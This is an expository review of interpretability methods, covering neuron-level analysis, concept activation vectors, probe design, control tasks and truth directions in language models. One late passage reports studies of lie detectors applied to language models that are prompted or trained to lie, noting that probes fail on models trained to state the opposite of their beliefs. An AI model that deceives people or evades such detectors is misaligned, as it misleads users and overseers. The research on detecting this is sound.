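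Inputs also show only what activates a unit, and its effect on the output may be easier to name. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a unit in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely. It does so both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the answer is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this unit doesn't mention John.

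### Are single neurons the model's own units?

All these methods build new units out of a network's activations. It is simpler to study the network's existing units, called neurons. Many researchers gave this up because neurons seemed incoherent. One famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores several unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those concepts.

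In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread this evidence. He blames faults in InceptionV1's design and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% are when the architecture includes later improvements and the size and training data stay the same. For language models, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

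Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers use as input. Very different inputs may activate a neuron, but its contribution varies only in strength and sign. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

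If this is right, the analyst has less influence on the result. Nobody has to choose a penalty or a dictionary size, and two analysts who study the same network will find the same neurons.

How many neurons an explanation would need is a separate question. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the active parts of one language model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, for example 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model against 37.9% in the smallest. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each word or piece of a word, so an explanation would have to cover more even if every neuron is clear.

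The evidence for coherence also depends on the texts that researchers run through a model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this objection to the Goodfire studies and points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to predict what models do in unexpected situations. A neuron that has one function in ordinary text may have another in text that nobody has tried.

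Someone also has to judge whether two things are related. The "John" neuron has one function if the category is the word "John", and two if the categories are software and evangelists. Shone and Dunlap's measure is based on the output, where the same word appears in both cases, so it counts the neuron as coherent. That is a sensible choice, but an analyst who wanted to know whether the model distinguishes people from programs would need a different measure.

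Coherent neurons also don't necessarily match the categories people care about. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People decide what counts as "harmful" for their own purposes, and a model may have no single neuron that matches their definition.

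## Whether the concept survives a change of examples

If a network has its own category for chairs, two analysts who collect different but fair samples of chair pictures should get very similar CAVs. If the CAVs differ a lot, at least one of them depends more on the pictures than on the network. An analyst can check for this with just a second set of examples.

### One network and two collections of pictures

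In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Their examples came from two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures), which both have labels for the objects in each picture.

They explained the network in three ways. The simplest method predicts the network's answer from the list of objects in a picture and reports which objects count most. The results for three of the scenes show how much the answer depended on the collection:

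| Scene | Most important objects with ADE20k | Most important objects with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

This method doesn't examine the network's internals, so they also used network dissection, which labels single neurons. They labelled 123 neurons once with each collection. According to the main text, 60 of them (49%) got very different labels, but the appendix lists 69 (56%). One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

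Such neurons might respond to both things. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked how well each of the 69 neurons matched both of its labels, and only seven matched both above the usual threshold of 0.04. Part of this check is weaker than it looks, because the two collections use different names for some things. Their table gives a match of exactly zero on ADE20k for every neuron that Pascal labels "bus" or "airplane", but ADE20k calls these things "autobus" and "plane", so the zeros may only reflect the difference in names. Comparisons with a name that both collections use are more convincing. For example, one neuron matched cars with a score of 0.055 on ADE20k but only 0.015 on Pascal, where its best label was "bus".

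Finally, they trained CAVs for 32 common objects. The CAVs detected their objects well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two CAVs for the same object pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.078 according to the text and 0.087 according to a table. The 32 values in the appendix, which range from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling", support the table. Two random directions in a layer of this size, with 512 units, would typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the two CAVs for an object have a little in common, but not much.

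Some of the difference comes from the pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Neither collection closely resembles the pictures that the network learned from. When Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer to reproduce its original answers, it did so for 75.7% of ADE20k's pictures and 63.7% of Pascal's, compared with 89.3% for a bird classifier tested on pictures like those in its training. The researchers recommend examples that resemble the network's training data. Their own experiment did not meet this standard, and two unrepresentative samples can give different results for a category that the network does have.

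### Why more examples may not help

A CAV varies partly because the analyst happens to draw some pictures and not others. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore treat it as a random vector whose distribution depends on where the examples come from. Their result is simplest for a CAV that subtracts the average activations of the negatives from those of the positives:

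E[v] = μ₊ − μ₋

Cov(v) = Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for all the pictures each source could supply, Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how much those activations vary, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of pictures drawn. As the analyst draws more pictures, the CAV's covariance shrinks towards zero, but the expected CAV does not change. Two analysts with different sources will therefore get precise estimates of different CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that a CAV converges as the analyst adds random negatives, but their proof does not cover a change of source, since they keep the positive pictures fixed and draw all the negatives from one source.

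Suppose a layer has one unit for stripes, one for cloth and one for fur. One analyst collects striped shirts, with average activations (1, 1, 0), and another collects zebras and tigers, with (1, 0, 1). Both use negatives that average (0, 0, 0). Their CAVs are then (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. If each collection had k extra features like cloth or fur, all as strong as the stripes and none shared between the collections, the cosine would be 1/(1 + k). With ten or eleven, it would fall to the level that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. Real features aren't this tidy, but the example shows that the cosine can be very low even when both CAVs contain the concept.

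The choice of negative examples can remove the difference between the two analysts' CAVs. If the first analyst uses plain shirts, (0, 1, 0), and the second uses lions and horses, (0, 0, 1), both CAVs become (1, 0, 0).

An experiment on language models suggests that random sampling can contribute very little to the difference between two estimates of a concept's direction. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, estimated directions for 17 concepts in 29 models from matched pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without. The average cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of the layers in which it takes shape was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it at 0.970. An analyst who compares two example sets therefore has to use the same layer for both.

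Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of negative examples "rather arbitrary" and warn that TCAV scores may depend strongly on it. To examine the worst case, they altered a CAV in a small image classifier to push the sensitivities of three classes towards signs they had chosen in advance. No honest analyst would do this, but the experiment shows that the procedure itself does little to prevent such manipulation.

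### How much a low cosine proves

Defenders of probes can object that cosine is the wrong measure, because many directions can separate the same small set of examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke used 100 training pictures for each of 148 kinds of object, and a flat boundary could separate every training set perfectly. Two boundaries that separate the same training set may lie at very different angles and still sort new pictures almost the same way.

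Two probes can have a low cosine and still give similar scores when activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, if two independent units, a and b, have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their scores, a + b and a − b, have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. It would be fairer to run both probes on the same new inputs and see how often they disagree. Ramaswamy and colleagues report how well each CAV does within its own collection, but not how well the ADE20k CAV for "chair" does on Pascal's chairs. Their two CAVs may agree more than the cosine suggests.

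Some evidence supports this reply. *Probing the Probes* compared several kinds of probe for "dog" by their TCAV scores on all 1,000 classes of an image network. The probes' scores rose and fell together from class to class, and most of the remaining difference was a small constant shift. For the dog breeds, a step along any of the CAVs raised the breed's output about 70% of the time. But all the probes were built from one collection of labelled pictures, so the comparison doesn't show whether the scores would change with a different collection.

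The direction that training finds is also not a random one among those that would work. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) probed for animals' sex and age in a network that recognizes individual animals. Two standard linear classifiers trained on the same pictures found almost the same direction in the later layers, partly because both methods favour the boundary with the widest margin on either side. *Probing the Probes*, however, found that a different training algorithm led to quite different weights. But Ramaswamy and colleagues used one method throughout, so their low cosines are more likely due to the pictures.

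The reply is also weaker for TCAV than for classification. A TCAV score depends on the dot product of the CAV and the gradient, and the gradient may point in a direction in which the activations vary little. With a gradient of (0.2, 1), the probe (1, 1) has a sensitivity of 1.2, and the probe (1, −1) has a sensitivity of −0.8. The analyst with the first probe would report that the concept raises the class's output, and the analyst with the second would report that it lowers it, even though their probes mostly agree about which pictures show the concept.

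### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Anyone who explains "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network learned to recognize beds and used them to recognize bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that this would be doubtful if beds were harder to learn than bedrooms. They measured difficulty by normalized average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures that contain something above pictures that don't, and is adjusted for how common that thing is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes.

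They used beds as an illustration and reported actual results for bathrooms. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%. The five concepts that counted most in its explanation all scored lower, so they were harder to learn than the class. They were toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Each of the ten scenes they examined had at least one concept among its top five that was harder to learn than the scene class.

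The comparison somewhat favors the scene classifier, because training adjusted all its layers to its labels, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of a finished network. A showerhead may also take up a tiny part of a picture. Still, TCAV uses the same kind of linear classifier, so a low score is a reason to doubt a CAV whatever its cause. If a CAV for "shower" mostly picks up tiles and mirrors, an explanation that appeals to showers shows little more than that the network associates bathrooms with typical bathroom features.

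### Probes that never saw the concept

Tiles are a spurious correlate of showers because they often appear with showers but aren't part of what makes something a shower. *Probing the Probes* examined how well a probe can do with spurious correlates alone.

For each of the 148 objects, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. When the object was a horse, for example, they then ran the probe on more pictures without horses until they had collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They trained a second probe with these false positives as its "horse" examples, so none of its training pictures contained a horse.

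On the same test, where half of the pictures contained the object and guessing would give 50%, the ordinary probes averaged 81% and the second probes 74%. The CAVs of the two probes had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together.

A probe can therefore reach 74% on new pictures from the same source without any examples of the concept, because a field or a fence may be enough for it to predict a horse.

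It is less clear how much of an ordinary probe's success comes from correlates. *Probing the Probes* attributes a significant part of that success to correlates, but its experimental design exaggerates the resemblance between the two probes. The first probe selected the second probe's examples, so the second partly learned to copy the first. Some of the false positives may also have been cows or donkeys, and not everything these animals share with horses is spurious.

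A further test, by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, avoids this problem. When they replaced the background of each test picture with a random one, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, not much better than guessing. In unaltered pictures, only about 16% of the positive evidence these probes used came from the object's area. A CAV for "building" relied heavily on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests the photograph was taken outdoors. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the network, since a horse in a kitchen is an unusual picture for the network as well as for the probe. But a drop this large would be surprising if the probes relied mainly on the objects.

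### Entangled concepts and the choice of negatives

Two concepts may be correlated in the network's own training data as well as in the analyst's pictures. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this with computer-drawn pictures of simple shapes in various colours and textures. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In the second network's training pictures, only triangles could be red. In the third network's, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

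In the first network, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity, and in the second they were slightly similar. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled. The third network may well have a single category for what the analyst describes with two words. The CAVs for mutually exclusive colours had negative cosines with each other, so a CAV for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green".

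They then tested which concepts mattered to the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers. In the second, "red" also had high scores. They regard the high scores for red as misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, whatever its colour. But the network could still be using red. Every red shape it had processed was a triangle, so it could treat red as evidence for the class without making mistakes. A picture of a red striped square would help to show whether it does.

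A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the example images. When the stripes were on the left in every example, the CAV depended mainly on the left side of the picture, so it represented something like "stripes on the left".

The most practical example from Nicolson and colleagues is a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. A doctor might want to know whether it uses features such as irregular streaks. Probes for such features were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negatives were random photographs of moles. The researchers therefore switched to negatives in which an expert had marked the feature as absent, and accuracy rose to 60% to 75%.

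But the new CAVs no longer matched their names. CAVs for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative cosines with all the others. This pattern did not appear when the negatives were random. The likely reason is that both concepts now shared a negative set, moles without visible vessels. Subtracting these from moles with regular or irregular vessels leaves "has vessels" in both cases, along with "regular" or "irregular".

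The TCAV scores did not reveal this. They were similar with either negative set and agreed across layers for many of the concepts. Irregular features had high scores for malignant moles, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores. An explanation can be stable and agree with expert opinion even when its CAVs represent something other than the intended concepts.

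### Truth probes and the word "not"

An analyst can change example sentences by adding a single word. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two methods that were supposed to reveal whether a language model takes a statement to be true. Azaria and Mitchell's method trains a small classifier on the model's activations for statements labelled true or false, while the method of Burns and colleagues uses no labels. In experiments on LLaMA 30B, which Levinstein and Herrmann summarize in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if the models had beliefs.

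Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation in 2024, after including negated statements. They found that truth takes up two directions in the activations. One of them, g, separates true from false statements of both kinds. The other, q, separates them too, but the opposite way round when the statement contains a negation. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, roughly,

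f(x) ≈ m + t g + t p q

where m is the average of all the activations. If every training statement is affirmative, p is always 1, and g and q can't be told apart. A probe that compares the averages of true and false statements will find g + q. On negated statements the difference between true and false lies along g − q, and the probe's success depends on

(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

If g is longer than q, the probe still works. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if q is longer, it labels true statements as false. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in the training set, the contributions of q cancel out and the probe recovers g.

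*Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier built on this idea was right about 94% of simple statements and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* later measured how much of the variation related to truth each direction accounts for at different depths of a Llama model with 32 layers. If g and q are at right angles, these shares are proportional to |g|² and |q|², and one can work out what should happen to a probe trained only on affirmative statements:

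| Layer | Share of g | Share of q | Expected result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | true and false reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | no better than guessing |
| Middle layers | dominant | declining | correct |

The first row fits the reversal that the same paper found in layers 4 to 10, and the last row fits its finding that the probes recover in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12, so *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* concludes that their two directions show a transitional stage in the model's processing, before a more general truth direction replaces them.

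*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the original criticism and suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. It trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on their negations, using Llama models of increasing ability. It reports good results for simple logical changes like these, but weaker ones for trivia and exam questions. It counted any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar.

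Examples can be too uniform in ways other than negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also used arithmetic statements such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and statements about how many cities on a list are in Germany. For these statements, a direction that separates true from false appeared only in later layers, and probes generalized less well as the number of steps increased. Instructing the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the direction, and could improve a probe's performance on other factual tasks. So a direction found with plain facts about cities may represent something like "matches a stored fact" more than truth in general.

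More varied examples seem to help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes trained on one task failed on others, but did better when trained on more than 40 datasets. They take this as support for the hopeful view that a model may contain a single boundary between true and false.

Results on lying are less encouraging. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models whose prompts gave them various reasons to lie. All four detectors worked better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models that had been trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Only a method that reads the model's written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used such reasoning to confirm what the models believed. The probes may have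 learned to recognize a model that is following a request to lie. The extra training may also have changed how these models represent their beliefs, in which case the examples aren't the only cause of the drop.

### What better examples can repair

Matching makes a feature equally common among the positives and the negatives, so the feature cancels in μ₊ − μ₋ and drops out of the expected CAV. Using pictures of the same field with and without a horse would remove the grass, just as using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes q. Abdelwahab and colleagues followed the same idea when they had a language model write pairs of texts for "ambition" and other concepts.

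Contrasting negatives, as in the relative CAVs of Kim and colleagues, rule out a particular alternative interpretation of the concept. For "regular streaks", moles with irregular streaks are better negatives than moles without streaks, because having streaks no longer separates the positives from the negatives. However, the resulting CAV represents only "regular rather than irregular", so where a mole without streaks falls along it means little.

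An analyst could add a probe's false positives to the negative set and train the probe again. *Probing the Probes* used false positives as fake examples of horses, but it recommends exploring this kind of retraining.

To check whether such repairs worked, the analyst needs test pictures from a different source. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* tested its probes for the sex of jaguars and polar bears on an individual or a zoo left out of training. A probe that had only learned which enclosure holds the females would fail on pictures from a new zoo. A random split into training and test pictures would not reveal this, because the same enclosures would appear in both.

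Matching works only for correlates that somebody has thought of, and it relies on correct labels. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people noticed 72% of the concepts present when they checked pictures against a list of eight, and 57% when the list had 32. Two people could therefore build quite different example sets from the same photographs.

Better examples also can't separate concepts that the network has merged. For the network that had been shown only red triangles, an analyst can draw blue triangles and red squares and see which side of the boundary they fall on. The results would show how the network extends its category to new cases, but "red" and "triangle" may both be poor names for that category.

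## Whether the form of the probe decides what kind of category is found

Two analysts using the same pictures can disagree about a network if they use different kinds of probe. One might subtract the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones, which treats a category roughly as the prototype account does. The other might compare each new picture with all the stored ones, which treats it as the exemplar account does. Each analyst can find categories that the other misses.

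### Probes that compare averages

Let m₊ be the average activations of the positive examples and m₋ those of the negatives. The simplest concept probe uses the direction v = m₊ − m₋ and puts its boundary halfway between the two averages. An input with activations x counts as an example if v · (x − (m₊ + m₋)/2) is positive. Multiplying out the squared distances to the two averages gives

|x − m₋|² − |x − m₊|² = 2v · (x − (m₊ + m₋)/2)

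The probe therefore classifies x as an instance of the concept exactly when x is closer to m₊ than to m₋. This is a prototype rule, with one prototype for the concept and another for everything else. But the score doesn't peak at the concept's prototype. If m₊ is at 2 and m₋ is at 0 on a line, an input at 10 scores higher than one at 2.

A trained linear classifier also compares an input with two reference points, because any flat boundary lies halfway between some pair of points. But training puts these points wherever they separate the examples best, which may be far from the averages.

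In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes trained CAVs unreliable for TCAV. Suppose a network classifies photographs of moles. Unit a responds to band-aids and bright light, and unit b responds only to bright light. Adding a band-aid changes the activations (a, b) by (1, 0), while light raises both units equally. If light is equally common in the two example sets, their averages also differ by (1, 0). But the best classifier has weights (1, −1), because a − b cancels the light and leaves only the band-aid. If the gradient for "melanoma" is (0.5, 1), adding a band-aid raises the output by 0.5, but the trained CAV gives a sensitivity of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

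Their alternative, the Pattern-CAV, reverses the direction of prediction. A classifier predicts the label t from the activations, whereas a Pattern-CAV h comes from predicting the activations from the label:

activations ≈ t h + b

The best-fitting h is the covariance of the activations with the label, divided by the label's variance. For yes-or-no labels, h points in the same direction as m₊ − m₋, so a Pattern-CAV is a difference of averages found by regression.

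To compare the methods, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to pictures of melanomas, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed single parts of computer-drawn birds. They took the change in activations between two versions of a picture as the concept's true direction. Pattern-CAVs were closer to it than trained CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of one network. This comparison favours a method that subtracts averages, since the true direction is a difference too, but TCAV is supposed to measure that difference. In another test, each class of bird could be recognized only by one part, such as its beak, so the networks had to use that part. Pattern-CAVs gave the most extreme TCAV scores possible in all three networks tested, while trained CAVs did so in only one.

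Trained boundaries were better at detecting when a concept was present, and Pahde and colleagues suggest using them for that. Pattern-CAVs also depend on balanced examples. If the pictures with band-aids were brighter by 1 on average, the averages would differ by (2, 1), and the Pattern-CAV would represent light as well. The trained classifier could still cancel the light by using a − b.

The two kinds of vector change differently when activations are rescaled. If one unit's activations are multiplied by 10 and the weights that read it are divided by 10, the network computes the same outputs. That unit's entry in the difference of averages grows tenfold, while the corresponding weight of an equivalent linear classifier shrinks to a tenth. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the two are different mathematical objects, although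 a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Rescaling can also change which average is nearer to a given example, just as attention to a dimension changes similarity in psychological models.

### Probes that compare examples

A kernel classifier measures how similar a new input is to stored examples. Its score has the form

score(x) = w₁k(x, a₁) + w₂k(x, a₂) + … + wₙk(x, aₙ) + b

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the stored examples, and k is a similarity that usually falls off quickly with distance. The weights are positive for examples of the concept and negative for non-examples. If all weights have the same size, the two sets are equally large and b is 0, the score is positive exactly when the summed similarity to the positives exceeds that to the negatives. This is the exemplar rule for choosing between two categories.

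In practice, training gives some examples more weight than others and drops many altogether. The result lies between psychology's exemplar and prototype accounts, which differ less than the long debate about them suggests. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) point out in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* that the technical difference is only how many reference points represent a category.

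Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), introduced kernel classifiers as an alternative to CAVs. They argued that a network that separates its classes with flat boundaries need not separate other concepts that way. For example, the last hidden layer might place tigers, lions, zebras and cows at the corners of a square, in that order. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can recognize all four animals. But the striped animals are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the plain ones, and the averages of the two groups are both at the centre of the square.

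A concept activation region is the part of activation space that a kernel classifier assigns to a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained kernel classifiers on 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, for networks that recognized handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and 200 species of birds. The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones on new examples, especially in the later layers. Those layers have fewer units, which makes it harder for a linear classifier's flat boundary to separate the examples.

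The researchers also replaced the TCAV score with a TCAR score, the share of a class's inputs that lie in the concept's region. They compared both scores with the share of inputs that people had labelled with the concept. The correlations for TCAR and TCAV were 1.00 and 0.60 on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds, where TCAV wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings.

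These correlations don't show that TCAR explains the networks better than TCAV does. TCAR measures how often a concept appears in a class, while TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the network's output for that class. A network that recognizes crows only by their beaks could get a high TCAR score for black wings if wing colour can still be read from its activations.

### One set of examples and two answers

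Take the category from the comparison of prototypes and exemplars, with members at 0, 1, 9 and 10, and let these be the activations of the positive examples in a layer with a single unit. The negatives have 4, 5, 5 and 6. Both averages are 5, so v is 0 and a difference-of-means probe finds nothing. A trained threshold at 2.5 classifies six of the eight examples correctly, but gives up on 9 and 10. An exemplar rule with similarity exp(−distance) handles new inputs easily:

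| New input | Similarity to positives | Similarity to negatives | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.06 | yes |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2.74 | no |
| 9.5 | 1.21 | 0.06 | yes |

What follows this layer determines which result describes the network. If this is the last hidden layer, each logit is a multiple of the activation plus a constant, so it can't be high at both ends of the activation's range and low in the middle. No single logit can then represent the category that the exemplar probe found, even though the grouping matters to the analyst.

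If another hidden layer follows, two units in it are enough to detect the category. If one computes max(0, 3 − x) and the other max(0, x − 7), their sum is 3, 2, 2 and 3 for the four positives and 0 for every negative, so a linear probe on that layer would separate the sets perfectly. The exemplar probe doesn't show whether the network has such units, only that the earlier layer contains the information they would need.

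TCAV would fail to detect the category even if the output equaled this sum. A small step upwards from 9 or 10 raises the sum, but the same step from 0 or 1 lowers it. The TCAV score would be 0.5, as if the concept had no consistent effect.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations. The last step in most language models is linear, so a linear probe suits the last layer. Earlier layers also have attention heads, which combine information from different words, so the researchers built a probe in the form of an attention head. It extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about the grammatical structure of an English sentence from the language model BERT, and far less from an untrained copy. But none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights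 that closely resembled this structure, so the result shows that the heads could read this information, but not whether they do.

Some probes fall between a flat boundary and a collection of stored examples. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that any family of probes that has limited capacity and remains the same under linear changes of coordinates must consist of polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree 1. A degree-2 probe can compute (x − 5)², which is at least 16 for the positives above and at most 1 for the negatives. In experiments on agreement between words, degree-2 probes had an AUC 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear probes.

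This quadratic rule classifies the eight examples the same way the exemplar rule does, but it represents a different category. It treats an input at 100 as a very strong member of the category because 100 is far from 5, even though that input has almost no similarity to any stored example.

The form of the probe matters less often than the case of a single unit suggests. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, used networks' activations to predict more than 500,000 human judgments about 10,000 small photographs. Prototype and exemplar models did about equally well, although exemplar models had usually predicted better in experiments with simple artificial stimuli. Simulations suggested that this was partly because the activations had many dimensions, which makes even complicated categories easier to separate with simple boundaries.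 The form of the probe should therefore matter most in layers with few units, or when a concept combines groups that the network represents separately.

### Probes that learn the category themselves

If a flexible probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the network may represent the concept in a more complicated way, or the probe may have learned the concept from its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random one of the 45 labels, which it kept in every sentence. ELMo had no reason to represent these labels, so a probe could learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on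 the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by far more on the task with random labels. The small gain on the real task is therefore not evidence of nonlinear structure in ELMo. But even the linear probe learned most of the random labels, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorization.

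Critics found weaknesses in the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that pure memorization is the best way to solve it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the method that appeared most selective on other evidence scored 74.48% on a control task, which by that measure would have made it the least selective.

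Researchers still used control tasks widely in 2026, often in adapted forms. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) defined a concept's decodability as the selectivity of a linear probe for it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 nonlinear probes and used a control task to show that most of those that fit their training examples had merely memorized them.

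The analyst has to choose what information the control probe can use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. A probe could do well by recognizing positions where success was common. The control therefore shuffled the labels within each position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and success. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

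Control tasks need a change to work with example sets made of pictures. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that they don't apply when all the test words are new, because the probe can't have memorized their labels. Most photographs also appear only once, so a probe trained on random labels would score about 50% on new ones, however flexible it was. An analyst studying a probe for "dog" could instead give each breed a random label and test the probe on new pictures of the same breeds. If the probe learned these arbitrary groups as easily as it learned "dog", its success with "dog" would be weak evidence that the network groups dogs together.

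High selectivity doesn't rule out spurious correlates either. Barez and colleagues take it as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but a horse probe that relies on grass would also do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, since grass doesn't predict random labels.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Analysts usually defend linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. If the hypothesis is true, a linear probe has the right form, and whatever a more flexible probe adds is suspect. The phrase became common after Nelson Elhage and colleagues made this claim in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that 612 papers had used the phrase by December 2025.

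Many concepts fit the hypothesis. The survey lists studies that found linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. There are also theoretical reasons to expect such directions. Networks consist largely of linear operations, which can easily handle linear features, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites work suggesting that gradient descent and next-word prediction together favour linear representations. It also cites a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

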